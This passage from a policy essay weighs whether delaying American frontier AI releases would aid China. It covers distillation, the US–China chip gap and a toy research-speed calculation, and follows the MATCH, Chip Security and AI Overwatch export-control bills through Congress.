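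In September, Amodei hoped for an extra "year or two", but a lead of 6 to 12 months cannot cover a delay of 12 to 24 months. To gain that much time without falling behind, the United States would have to slow China down as well, or reach an agreement with it. The September plan therefore requires global coordination, although Amodei presents it as the last and hardest step.

The best argument that slowing down helps China is that a wait does the most damage near full RSI. At a tenfold speed-up, waiting 90 days for each of two generations would use up nearly all of a six-month lead. Being first might matter most at that point, because the country that automated AI research first could gain a permanent lead over the other. An American law would also leave Chinese companies free to use each new model on the day they finish it.

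Two things weaken this argument. First, companies that trail the American ones can train on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, so when American companies release models later, some Chinese progress comes later too. Second, automated research runs on chips, and China has far fewer of them than the United States.

### Chips

Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei will reportedly make 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips this year. Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* estimates that this is less than 1% of the production of American-designed chips, adjusted for quality. Both sources favour tighter controls, and the 1% figure overstates China's disadvantage because Chinese companies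 also use foreign chips. But they agree that China is well behind in the quality and number of chips it makes.

China can be only months behind with so few chips because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. A company with less computing power can therefore match last year's frontier. China would have much more trouble keeping up once AI did the research. Cotra's assumption that progress on methods rises with the square root of labour multiplied by computing power for experiments gives a rough idea of the effect. If China has as many researchers as the United States but a tenth of the computing power, its methods improve at √0.1, or about a third, of the American rate. If AI agents do all the labour, labour also depends on chips, so China has a tenth of both and the rate falls to √(0.1 × 0.1), or a tenth. The numbers are invented, but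 the example suggests that China's shortage of chips would hurt it most in the same period when waiting would set the United States back most.

Amodei wants Congress to pass three export control measures that would help maintain this shortage. The MATCH Act would have the State Department work with allies to stop China from getting the machines that make advanced chips, and the United States could impose controls on its own if the allies delayed. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking for advanced chips sold abroad, to make smuggled ones easier to find. The AI Overwatch Act would subject chip exports to congressional oversight, which Lawfare compares to that for arms sales. Heritage Action's *Stop Giving China Our AI Chips* emphasises that the act would give American buyers priority.

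These bills could undermine the request for Beijing's cooperation, because a government that believes Washington is trying to hold it back has less reason to accept limits or admit inspectors. But the United States could also offer to relax controls in return for an agreement. Location tracking could help both sides verify one, because an inspector checking whether a country is training a forbidden model has to start by finding the chips. Huawei's chips would need similar tracking, which only China could require.

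In July the three measures looked likely to pass as part of the annual defence bill. *Tech* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks's website, reported that the Senate's version would include all three and that a House committee had advanced its own versions with support from both parties. By August, Semafor reported opposition from the White House, while three conservative groups urged House leaders to keep the measures in the bill. Amodei was still asking Congress for all three on 30 November.
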